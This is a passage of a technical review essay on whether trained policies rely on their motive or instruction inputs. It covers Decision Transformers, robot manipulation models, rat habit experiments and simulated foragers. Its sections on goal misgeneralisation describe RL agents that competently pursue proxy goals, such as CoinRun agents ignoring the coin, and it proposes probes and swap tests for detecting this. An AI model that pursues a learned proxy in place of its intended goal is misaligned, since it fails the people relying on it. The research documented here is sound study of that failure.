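A Decision Transformer learns from recorded runs. Each step is labeled with the reward the run collected from then on, and the network learns to predict the recorded action from that label and from recent states and actions. To use the trained network, an operator sets a target total reward, and the software subtracts each reward as the agent collects it. The target is more like a drive than a fixed instruction is, because it falls as the agent collects reward, much as hunger falls as a forager eats.

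In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) gave such agents seven evenly spaced targets from 0 to 100, roughly the lowest and highest returns in the recordings. Trained on recordings from a half-trained policy, the Decision Transformer missed its target by an average of 37.3 points with a simulated ant and 36.9 with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. An agent that ignored the target would miss by an average of 36.7 points if it always scored 80, and by only 28.6 if it always scored 50.

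Those recordings contain few runs with unusual returns, so they give the network little practice with different targets. With more varied recordings, the average miss for HalfCheetah dropped to 7.2. But the ant's average miss was still 23.2, and its score stayed about the same whatever the target. In these runs, the ant kept collecting reward at a steady rate after it had reached its target, so the remaining target fell in an almost straight line to well below zero.

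Tanaka and colleagues trace the problem to the network's attention, the weights that set how much each input contributes to the next layer. The first layer gave very little weight to the remaining target, and their redesigned network tracks targets more closely. Low attention is a plausible cause, but attention weights are a poor way to test whether a network uses an input. Park and colleagues found that robots failed to act on corrections whether the corrections received much attention or little.

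Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested many more targets and found "almost no sensitivity" to them in HalfCheetah. On the recordings from a half-trained policy, the Decision Transformer's typical error was 29.2 points. A simple calculation shows how poor that is. If targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an agent always scores c, its root-mean-square error is

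$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2}{12}+(c-50)^2}$$

The Decision Transformer's usual score on this task is 42.6, and an agent that always scored 42.6 would have an error of 29.8. Being given the target therefore reduced its error by less than a point.

Yang and Zhang's method, Q-Align DT, penalises the policy during training when a higher target leads to actions with lower estimated value. They compared it with the Decision Transformer and with QT and QCS, two variants that push the policy towards high-value actions. The table gives averages over nine tasks. The score is the usual benchmark result, and the error measures how far agents were from their targets.

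| Method | Average score | Average target error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-Align DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS score much higher than the Decision Transformer but follow their targets less closely. Yang and Zhang attribute this to the push towards high-value actions, which applies even when the operator asks for a low score. On one walking task, QT's error was 63.7, close to the 68.9 that the formula gives for an agent that always achieves QT's best score. Q-Align DT scored highest and followed its targets most closely, so a policy doesn't have to give up performance to respond to its target.

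### A robot that did better without its subgoals

In *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots learn long tasks, first by imitation and then from reward. One task is to put a pan in the sink, put a sponge in the pan and turn on the water. A common approach gives the current subgoal both to the policy and to the critic, the network that estimates the value of each action. *VADAR* deliberately gives it only to the critic.

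On Tool-Hang, a task that involves careful contact between objects, the policy that was not given the subgoal learned more smoothly and ended with a higher success rate. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the subgoal input causes problems when one subgoal changes to the next. They conclude that giving subgoals to the policy is "often unnecessary", and their full method, which also trains the policy on the value of later subgoals, works without that input.

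Removing the subgoal input helped only in some settings. With a different learning algorithm, policies with and without subgoals did about equally well on Tool-Hang and a two-armed task. On the pan-and-sponge task, policies that kept the input came close to the full method once they too learned from the value of later subgoals, which seems to have mattered more there than removing the input.

A policy can also easily do without being told its subgoals, because it can infer most of them from the positions of the objects. If the pan is in the sink and the sponge is on the counter, the next subgoal is to pick up the sponge. A forager's camera, however, doesn't show its energy. If designers gave energy only to the critic, the critic could learn that a meal is worth more to a hungry forager, but the policy would still eat with the same probability whenever its view and memory were the same.

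### Optimising performance alone

Given Saxena and colleagues' result, a designer who cares only about hanging the tool should drop the subgoal input. The robot performs at least as well without it, and nobody has to work out the current subgoal while the robot runs. A policy that ignores a signal is a problem only for someone who expects the signal to control behaviour, perhaps because they plan to change the signal later.

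That designer can't rely on performance to preserve the link between the signal and the policy's behaviour. If the policy can infer the signal from the scene, choosing the highest-scoring policy does not favour one that uses the signal, and the QT and QCS results show that pursuing a high score can weaken the link further. Success rates can also hide improvements. A team that measured only task success would have had little reason to keep Park and colleagues' relabelled data, even though the robots had become much more responsive.

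Test scores can show whether a policy uses its instructions if the tests include scenes like those in LIBERO's Goal tasks, where the same view calls for different actions depending on the instruction. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more such scenes for training. For evaluation, designers could report the score alongside the result of a swap test and reject a policy that fails either.

### Which conclusions apply to drives

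If a policy can infer an input signal from the scene alone, a high score is not evidence that it uses the signal itself. This applies to any input, whether a sentence or an energy level.

Success is weaker evidence that a policy uses its drives than that it uses its instructions. In LIBERO's Goal tasks, only the instruction specifies the task, so a policy that succeeds must be using it. A forager that eats and drinks at the right times in ambiguous scenes may be using a learned proxy instead of its drives.

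The rates measured in these experiments do not carry over to drives and emotions. They come mostly from policies trained by imitation, and a policy that learns from reward may take longer to start using a signal it has neglected. It is also unclear whether a changing signal is harder to ignore. Park and colleagues' results suggest that a policy learns to respond to a signal that changes within an episode, yet the Decision Transformer often ignores its target, which changes with every reward.

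To address these gaps, researchers could train one group of foragers with energy held constant within each episode and another with energy that changes normally, then compare how the trained policies do on swap tests. They could also repeat Saxena and colleagues' comparison on foragers, with hunger in place of subgoals. This would settle the question that the missing-input experiment in *EVAAA* left open.

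## Animal experiments on habits that persist after the need is gone

Rats that have had long practice pressing a lever for food may keep pressing it even when they no longer want the food. This is the best-known report of a motive losing its influence as training continues, though psychologists dispute how general the effect is. In other experiments, rats responded correctly to a need they had never felt before. We would not expect this from an agent that learns about its needs only from experience.

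### Making the food unwanted

The standard test for a habit is outcome devaluation, which the psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unwanted by letting the rat eat its fill or pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so it cannot learn from new pellets that pressing has become pointless. Psychologists call its behaviour goal-directed if it presses less than a rat that still wants the food, and a habit if it presses just as much.

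The large-meal version resembles a swap test because it changes the rat's hunger but not the lever. It is less precise because a meal changes more than one variable in the rat. The nausea version changes the value of one food without changing hunger, so it tests whether pressing depends on what the lever delivers.

In 1982, C. D. Adams trained rats to press a lever for food until they had made either 100 or 500 rewarded presses, then put them off the food by pairing it with nausea. The rats with 100 presses cut back, but those with 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been paired with nausea.

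Anthony Dickinson argued that habits form because behavior becomes steady, not because of the amount of training itself. Early on, a rat's rate of pressing varies, and it gets more food when it presses more. After long practice it presses steadily, so it no longer experiences the link between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Similarly, a forager that eats at every bush would never find out what happens when it walks past one.

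This account predicts that habits should form more easily when pressing faster brings little extra food. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a delay and the next press collects it. Suppose the delay averages 10 seconds and the rat presses at random moments. If it goes from one press per second to two, the average time between rewards falls from 11 seconds to 10.5, so it gets only about 5% more food. Rats do tend to be less sensitive to devaluation after training on interval schedules. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* reports that the schedule also mattered when rats worked for sweetened alcohol, even after limited training.

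Longer training does not always have the effect Adams found. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation, so sensitivity rose and then fell with longer training. Comparing only the 2-day and 16-day groups would have suggested that training length made no difference. The networks that Singh and colleagues trained to copy labels went through a similar rise and fall.

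The type of reward and the task can also matter. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), rats working for sucrose became less sensitive to devaluation than rats working for grain pellets, although both groups pressed at similar rates. Each group had only five rats. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (2020) studied rats that approach a lever because it signals food, even though they don't need to press it to get the food. Their responses to the lever became more sensitive to devaluation with extended training.

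### Attempts to create habits in people

One earlier human study, by Tricomi and others in 2009, found the effect Adams had reported. Its 31 participants pressed keys for snacks, and those who trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who trained for one. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed each time.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
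|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Press a key for snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Press a key for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 16 blocks of 20 seconds | 96 blocks of 20 seconds |

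The last two experiments closely copied the 2009 study. In New York, participants ate one snack until they wanted no more of it, then saw the cues for both snacks. After one day of training, their pressing rate rose by 0.42 presses per second for the snack they still wanted and fell by 0.24 for the other, a gap of 0.66. After three days of training, the gap was 0.84. The longer-trained group was slightly more sensitive to devaluation, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

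The five failures vary in strength as evidence. In the coin experiment and the New York snack experiment, the data were about four times as likely if training length made no difference to sensitivity as if it did. In the shock and noise experiments, the data were about equally likely either way. The shock experiment also compared very short training with moderate training, so it provides little evidence about the effect of thousands of repetitions.

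Later work has not settled the dispute. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and did not detect habits either. But *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) found less sensitivity to devaluation after longer training in a phone game that people played in daily life. The most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they trained more and collected more rewards. This fits Dickinson's view that habits do not depend only on the amount of practice.

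### How a model can ignore hunger and still speed up

*A normative perspective on motivation* (Niv, Joel and Dayan, 2006) treats a motivational state as a rule that assigns a value to each outcome, so food is worth more to a hungry rat than to a thirsty one. In goal-directed choice, the animal predicts the outcome of each action and values it according to its current state. In habitual choice, it uses a stored value for each action, which summarises past rewards but does not record what they were.

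Suppose a hungry rat has a 20% chance of getting food from a lever and a 20% chance of getting water from a chain. If food is worth 10 and water 2, the stored values are 2.0 for the lever and 0.4 for the chain. The rat then becomes thirsty, so food is now worth 1 and water 10. Goal-directed choice recalculates the values as 0.2 for the lever and 2.0 for the chain, and the rat pulls the chain. Habitual choice still uses 2.0 and 0.4, so the rat presses the food lever until new experience changes the stored values. *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic* (Niv, 2007) makes this prediction for a rat trained extensively while hungry.

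In Niv's account, a need can still affect how *fast* a habit runs. Acting quickly takes effort, but acting slowly delays every later reward. If an action that takes time τ costs c/τ in effort, and rewards normally arrive at a net rate R, the total cost is

$$\frac{c}{\tau}+R\,\tau$$

which is lowest at τ = √(c/R). If hunger makes food four times as valuable and R rises fourfold, the best speed doubles for every action, including those that lead to water. This would explain why hungrier rats also work harder for water. It also means that an experimenter who measured only speed could conclude that hunger controls the habit, even though hunger has no effect on which lever the rat chooses.

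Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), an earlier paper than their 2014 one, express the same idea through the drive. If the animal learned its habits in internal state H₀ and is now in state H₁, it rescales every stored value Q₀ by the same factor:

$$Q_1=\frac{D(H_1)}{D(H_0)}\,Q_0$$

The rule goes wrong when the forager's needs change unevenly. With energy at 60 and water at 70, its drive is 50, and eating is worth 16.0 and drinking 9.6. If water then drops to 40, the drive rises to 72.1 and the rule raises the values to 23.1 for eating and 13.8 for drinking. The forager therefore eats more eagerly, even though the true rewards are now 10.0 for eating and 18.3 for drinking. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the rule produces sensible behaviour only if all needs grow or shrink in the same proportion.

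Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, offer another explanation for persistent responding. With long training, an animal's expectation of a particular food may become as vague as "tasty food". A rat that has become ill from one food might keep working for it because the vague expectation is still attractive. The rat would fail a devaluation test even though it was still acting on an expected outcome, and hunger in general might still affect how it responds.

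### A sudden appetite for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, gave rats a need they had never experienced. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

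The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so this state was new to them. The next day, the salt lever appeared without salt water. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared that day. Their responses to the other two levers did not change. When their salt balance returned to normal, much of the attraction disappeared.

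The rats had not tasted the salt water in their new state, so they could not have learned that they would now like it. Robinson and Berridge note that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat a lever as attractive. But that does not explain why they suddenly approached the salt lever but still ignored the lever that signalled nothing.

We would not expect a policy that receives salt need only as a learned input to behave this way. Suppose the input is 0 throughout training because the agent never lacks salt. Gradient updates are proportional to the input, so they never change the weights on it. When the input jumps to 1 in the test, its effect depends on the network's initial weights. This might happen to push the agent towards a lever, but nothing in training would have made it favour the *salt* lever. If the input is instead constant at a nonzero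 value, training can adjust its weights, but the input then only adds a fixed offset that carries no information about need.

Stored values also fail, because the salt lever's value is negative and Keramati and Gutkin's rule would multiply it by a positive number, which could make the lever more repulsive but never attractive. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes the reversal with a factor κ that reflects the animal's current state. The version that Robinson and Berridge apply to salt adds the logarithm of κ to the learned value, so a learned value of −2 stays at −2 when κ is 1 but becomes about +1 when κ is 20. This allows the sign to change, but the brain must still determine which cue's value to change.

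Dayan and Berridge argue that this requires the rat to know what the lever predicts. If the rat expects saltiness and its current state makes saltiness attractive, the lever can become attractive without new learning. The lever might activate some of the same sensory responses as salt itself, and the rat could value those responses according to its present need, which would not require elaborate planning.

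In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes contrasts the salt result with experiments by Dickinson and Balleine, where a new need did not always change behaviour so quickly. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty instead of hungry, they did not favour the sugar-water lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

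In one experiment that Byrnes cites, rats trained while hungry and tested when full kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap to reach the food, so hunger affected the last step but not the first. Byrnes suggests that innate circuits can respond to a need when the animal expects the outcome almost immediately, but that this expectation fades over even a few seconds and extra steps. Dayan and Berridge put more weight on the difference between responding to a cue and choosing an action for its result. The smell of food at the flap could also explain the rats' behavior, though later work that Byrnes describes supports a role for closeness to the outcome.

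### How far the comparison with artificial agents goes

The rise and fall that Iguchi and colleagues found is another reason to test copies of a forager saved at different points in training. It may also help to test each action separately, because a forager could behave like the rats that pressed the lever but left the flap shut. It might walk to a bush regardless of its energy but eat only when its energy is low.

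The animal experiments do not show that a forager will lose its reliance on energy with practice. Models of habit are built so that the current need plays no part in choosing between actions. A forager's network, by contrast, receives its energy level at every step, and *Neural Networks With Motivation* (2021) shows that networks with such an input can learn to act on changing needs. Many psychologists also explain habits as a shift of control from one brain system to another. A forager with a single network has no separate habit system to take over, although training may still lead it to a different strategy.

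The salt result carries over even less directly, because evolution may have given rats circuits that link salt deficiency to the taste of salt. If designers add a salt level to the forager but keep it constant in training, they should not expect the forager to look for salt the first time the level falls. To get that behavior, they would have to vary the level during training or build in a calculation that values salt according to current need.

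## Learned substitutes for the motive and how they fail in new conditions

A forager that tracks its energy by counting steps and meals eats at the right times only while every step uses the same amount of energy. If that amount changes, its estimate becomes wrong and it eats at the wrong times, even though the energy variable still shows the true level. A network can learn a proxy like this from what the agent sees, from elapsed time or from a memory of the agent's actions.

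### A forager that counts steps

Suppose a meal restores a forager's energy to 100%, and its energy falls by 1% a step throughout training. The forager's network counts steps since the last meal, and the forager looks for food 50 steps after a meal, when the count implies an energy level of 50%. The level implied by the count matches the real energy reading at every step of training.

In deployment, the ground is steeper, and energy falls by 2% a step. The forager that counts steps still starts looking for food at step 50, when its actual energy level is zero.

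| Energy lost per step | Step at which a reading forager starts | Step at which a counting forager starts | Real energy of the counting forager then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 50 | 75% |
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1.5% | 34 | 50 | 25% |
| 2% | 25 | 50 | 0% |

When the nearest bush is 10 steps away, the counting forager runs out of energy before reaching it if energy falls by more than about 1.7% a step. When energy falls more slowly than in training, the forager merely eats too early.

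A visible cue can also substitute for the motive. If berries take 50 steps to grow back, a forager can use a full bush on its usual route as a sign that it last ate there about 50 steps ago. In a cold season the berries grow back more slowly, and a forager that waits for a full bush goes hungry.

Agents can learn to keep time even without memory. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to watch two flashes on a screen, wait for as long as the gap between them, and then look at a target. In agents with a recurrent layer, activity rose between the flashes and fell back afterwards, like a counter running up and then down. Agents without memory learned the task too, though more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash they moved their gaze along a fixed path, so its position showed how much time had passed. If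 a designer removes a forager's memory to stop it counting steps, the forager may therefore still learn to track time by its position along its route.

An agent can also learn to use its location in place of a signal it received earlier. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze in which a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals will give a reward. The trained agent takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. Its location then reveals the colour, so it can forget the signal. When the researchers added ice that made agents slip from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the policy creates the correlation it depends on. They cite earlier reports of agents that relied on timers, body postures or sequences of past actions, and *Breaking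 Habits* (2025) lists further cases.

A forager that turns left when hungry and right when thirsty could likewise use its location instead of its hunger and thirst readings. It has less reason to do so than the maze agent, because it receives its energy level at every step, while the maze agent saw its signal only once and had to remember it.

### An internal clock for day and night

The most detailed study of a learned timing signal, *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Labash, Stelzer and colleagues, 2023), used foraging agents that had no drive. They lived in a small grid where 20 steps of daylight alternated with 20 steps of darkness. An agent gained 1 point for each item of food and lost 2.5 points for each step it spent away from home at night. It could sense whether it was light or dark, but not how long the light would last. Getting home took at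 least four steps, so to avoid the penalty it had to leave the food before the light changed.

The trained agent nearly always got home on time or at most four steps late. Labash and colleagues then gave it four normal days followed by four days of constant light or constant darkness. Activity in its 128 memory cells kept rising and falling about once every 40 steps, and the agent kept leaving the food area periodically, so the network had learned a rhythm that continued without the daily light cycle. A network that started a new count at each dawn could have done equally well in training, but its count would have stopped once there were no more dawns.

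To find when the rhythm arose, the team tested the network under constant light after each early training episode. The memory cell they plotted was almost inactive until about episode 55, then began to cycle. Its swings grew until about episode 100, but each cycle lasted roughly 40 steps from the start. The other cells followed a similar pattern. Labash and colleagues identify the sudden onset of cycling as a bifurcation, where a small change in a system's parameters produces a new kind of behaviour. Agents trained this way were still not earning a positive reward after about 5,000 episodes, so the network seems to have contained a clock long before the agent could use it well.

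Over the full 37,500 episodes, the rhythm persisted in tests with constant light but appeared and disappeared in tests with constant darkness. Labash and colleagues suggest that the agent needs to anticipate dusk but can simply wait for dawn.

The rhythm also adjusted to shifted days without further training. When the second day's light or darkness lasted 10 steps longer, the agent left the food too early on day 3, improved over the next two days and was synchronized again by day 6. After day and night were swapped, it needed about four cycles to adjust. A single step of unexpected light or darkness could also move the clock. In one network, light in the early morning moved it forward and darkness moved it back. A second network, trained separately, responded mainly to missing light around dawn, so the same training had produced two ways of correcting the clock.

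The correction was only partial with a 46-step day. The rhythm shifted to the new period but was out of phase with the light, and the agent left the food too early to earn the best reward. Even on normal days, the agent left home a few steps late after day 4, probably because training episodes had lasted only four days.

A forager that occasionally corrects its internal count using its energy reading should likewise fail less badly than one that only counts. It would also be harder to test, because a swap test that records only the next action could miss an effect that appears later. Labash and colleagues, for example, measured the clock's shift the day after a single step of light.

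### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that depends on a proxy may still act skilfully when the proxy fails. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. Goal misgeneralisation, as the paper defines it, occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. The formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is for a goal-seeking agent and for an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, the probability of being goal-seeking was 0.9999 for an agent that walked efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point moved.

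In their best-known example, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but usually ignored the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) later measured the coin's influence. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and this small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

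Langosco and colleagues also found that the policy and its critic had learned different proxies. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it every one of the 114 times it got there. A critic's estimate labelled "hope" or "fear" may not explain the agent's behaviour, because the estimate may depend on one cue and the actions on another.

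Later work examined how much variation in training prevents the problem. In the original CoinRun experiment, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal called for different behaviour. In two of its maze games, standard training went wrong until that share reached about 10%, while in a third about 1% was enough. Because the threshold differs between tasks, none of these percentages can be assumed to hold for a forager whose rate of energy loss varies in a few training episodes.

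The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one coloured shape and then, in many cases, another. After the second stage, agents were still attracted to what they had learned to seek in the first. When the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, agents learned less about the new feature.

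The counting forager is a borderline case of goal misgeneralisation. It still goes to the right place, but on the wrong schedule, and whether it meets the definition depends partly on what counts as low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally specify this. A forager that loses 1.5% a step and finds a bush in time may earn almost as much as before, even though its energy reading doesn't affect when it eats.

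### Locating a goal inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network controlled a mouse in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top-right region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right region. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes to the two places split, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

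About halfway through the network, activity is arranged in 128 grids, called channels, that roughly map onto the maze. By inspecting these channels, the team found 11 whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity in those 11 with activity recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the split changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. This swap test inside the network shows that the channels influenced behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese.

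The researchers could also steer the mouse by raising one of the layer's 32,768 activity values, which often drew it towards the matching part of the maze, though not to every location. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

Some edits worked in only one direction. The team recorded how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity. Subtracting that change made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Someone who only tried adding it might have concluded that the cheese signal did nothing. Edits to a forager's internal hunger signal could mislead in the same way, so a tester should both raise and lower the signal.

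### Correct information that a shortcut overrides

A network can contain the right information, use it, and still act mostly on something else. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested six robot models on reaching for a named object that had been moved from its training location. Five of the models almost always reached for the old location. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

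The researchers then left the objects in place and asked for a different one. Three models went to the location of the scene's original task regardless of the instruction. The other three, including π0.5, usually went to where the newly named object had been in training, as if they used its name to look up a memorized location.

In π0.5, the words of an instruction can influence the robot's movements through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, the object's name passes to the part of the network that processes the image, and information from the image then passes to the part that generates movements. In the direct pathway, the instruction passes straight to the movement part. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway separately. They counted only reaches that a shortcut could not explain, which lowered the starting figure from 42 to 29.

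| π0.5 | Correct reaches out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Objects moved, nothing blocked | 29 |
| Objects moved, grounding pathway blocked | 0 |
| Objects moved, direct pathway blocked | 64 |
| Objects in their training places, direct pathway blocked | 199 |

The robot's few correct reaches depended on the grounding pathway, while the direct pathway pulled it back to the old location. In familiar scenes both pathways pointed to the same place, so blocking the direct one made almost no difference.

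Their correction strengthens one pathway and weakens the other while the robot is running, with no further training. π0.5 generates a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps. Let v be the change it predicts at one step. The researchers compute this change again with each pathway blocked, which gives the contribution of each:

$$v_g=v-v_{\text{grounding blocked}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{direct blocked}}$$

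For this purpose, blocking the grounding pathway means only that the main camera's image cannot draw on the object names. The robot then uses

$$\tilde v=v+5\,v_g-v_d$$

which removes the direct contribution and adds five times the grounding contribution.

| Test | Ordinary π0.5 | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, LIBERO Object: reached | 22.0% | 52.6% |
| Moved objects, LIBERO Object: task completed | 16.6% | 40.8% |
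| Moved objects, average of three groups: reached | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Original tasks: completed | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| New layouts, LIBERO-Plus: completed | 85.8% | 82.5% |

The improvement on moved objects is large, but the researchers chose the multipliers using some of the same starting positions they later used to evaluate the robot. An earlier approach, which strengthened the whole instruction, lowered the average share of moved objects the robot reached from 62.6% to 61.1% because it also strengthened the shortcut.

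The correction depends on information the network already has. It did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name the model barely connected to the object in the image. Among objects moved more than 30 cm, the correction raised the share of objects reached from 24% to 50%. Replacing the grounding contribution with a push in the object's true direction raised that share to 81%, so the model's own signal was still too weak or too inaccurate for these objects.

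A forager's energy reading might similarly draw it towards food at step 25 while its step count keeps it on patrol until step 50. Weakening the count's influence would then help without any new learning. However, the pathways in π0.5 are easy to block because it processes its image, instruction and movements in separate groups of units. A small recurrent network may mix the energy reading and the count in the same units, leaving no connection that carries only one of them.

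### Encoded information that does not control action

Researchers often test whether a network contains a motive by training a probe, a simple model that predicts the motive from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, that activity contains information about the motive, but the policy may not act on it.

A policy can encode energy without using it to choose actions. Suppose a forager's network has two hidden units. One copies the energy reading, the other estimates energy from the step count, and the actions depend only on the second. A probe of the hidden layer would recover true energy perfectly, but changing the reading would never change an action. Because energy is an input, some trace of it probably survives in the early layers of almost any forager, including an untrained one.

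*Encoded but Not in Control* reports this gap between encoding and control in two robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in both, which is not surprising because they read the part of the network that processes the instruction's words. Yet when the instruction named a different object in the same scene, π0.5 went for the original object in 86.5% of simulated trials and the requested one in 13%. For GR00T, the figures were 96.5% and 1.3%.

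The same work illustrates its explanation with a case in which π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce after the instruction changed to barbecue sauce. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this case may be unusual, because barbecue sauce was the object whose name they found to be weakly connected to its image. For other objects, attention followed the name, but the robot still reached for the wrong place.

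Probing for a learned proxy is also difficult if energy always falls by 1% a step in training, because the step count then predicts true energy exactly and a probe trained on those runs could be reading either one. The tester has to apply the probe, unchanged, to runs in which energy falls at a different rate. If it reads 50% at step 50 when real energy is zero, it is reading the step count. Replacing the activity that the probe reads, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels, then shows whether the count controls the forager's actions.

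### Measuring how far the variable and the proxy diverge

If m is the motive variable and m̂ is the proxy's value as read by such a probe, their divergence under a set of conditions C is the average gap

$$\Delta_C=\mathbb{E}_C\,|m-\hat m|$$

For the counting forager, the gap is zero when energy falls by 1% a step. When energy falls by 2% a step, the gap grows by one point per step and averages 25.5 points over the first 50 steps. Even a large gap affects behaviour only if the policy uses the proxy.

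A second measure compares actions and needs no probe. Brown and Young score their predictions of agents' choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the observed and predicted probabilities match and grows as they separate. Here the prediction can be how the forager behaved in training at the same energy level. Suppose it headed for the bush with probability 0.9 at an energy of 20. In deployment, at the same energy but with a count that implies 60, it does so with probability 0.2. The divergence is

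$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1}\approx1.36$$

This figure shows that energy no longer predicts behaviour as it did in training, but not why. Unfamiliar scenery could also disrupt the policy, so the tester should change the rate of energy loss without changing anything the forager sees.

The step at which the forager starts looking for food can then show how much it depends on each quantity. Suppose it gives weight w to its energy reading and 1−w to its count, and starts looking when the weighted average reaches 50. If energy falls by 2% a step, it starts at step

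$$n=\frac{50}{1+w}$$

The forager relies only on the reading if it starts at step 25, and only on the count if it starts at step 50. A start at step 40 means the reading has a weight of 0.25. If the forager waits until step 60, no mixture of the two fits, and the tester should look for another cue, such as the berries growing back.

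## Training methods that make the policy depend on the motive

The most direct way to make a forager use its hunger reading is to train it in situations where nothing else reveals whether it is hungry. Designers can build such situations, create them afterwards from stored experience, or change the training so that other cues become harder to use. Researchers have tested several such methods on simulated cars, robot arms and simulated runners that follow commands or target scores. Apparently, no one has published a test of whether any of them makes a homeostatic agent rely more on its needs.

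### Breaking the link between scene and need

Decorrelation means arranging training so that the forager's other inputs cannot predict its need. Suppose the forager usually reaches bushes hungry and pools thirsty, so that the scene predicts its need 95% of the time. A policy that ignores the need and follows the scene then chooses wrongly in 5% of cases. If the designers put both a bush and a pool in every scene and toss a coin to decide whether the forager is hungry or thirsty, the same policy chooses wrongly in 50% of cases.

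Decorrelation also removes the cue's early advantage. In the linear model of two competing inputs, the cue gained weight because it usually agreed with the correct answer. If the cue is independent of the need, its agreements and disagreements cancel, so gradient descent leaves its weight at zero on average and the motive gets all the weight.

If the designers decorrelate the scene from the energy reading in only a tenth of the episodes, a policy that follows the scene still makes the wrong choice just 9.5% of the time. Those episodes must also look like the rest, because if they all take place in a special arena, the policy can learn to use its energy reading there and follow the scene everywhere else.

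A policy can ignore its motive even when the motive is fully uncorrelated with the environment, if wrong choices reduce the reward too little. Fumarola and Ruan chose their agent's mood independently of the maze, yet three of their 12 simplest networks ignored the mood.

### Stopping memory from restoring the link

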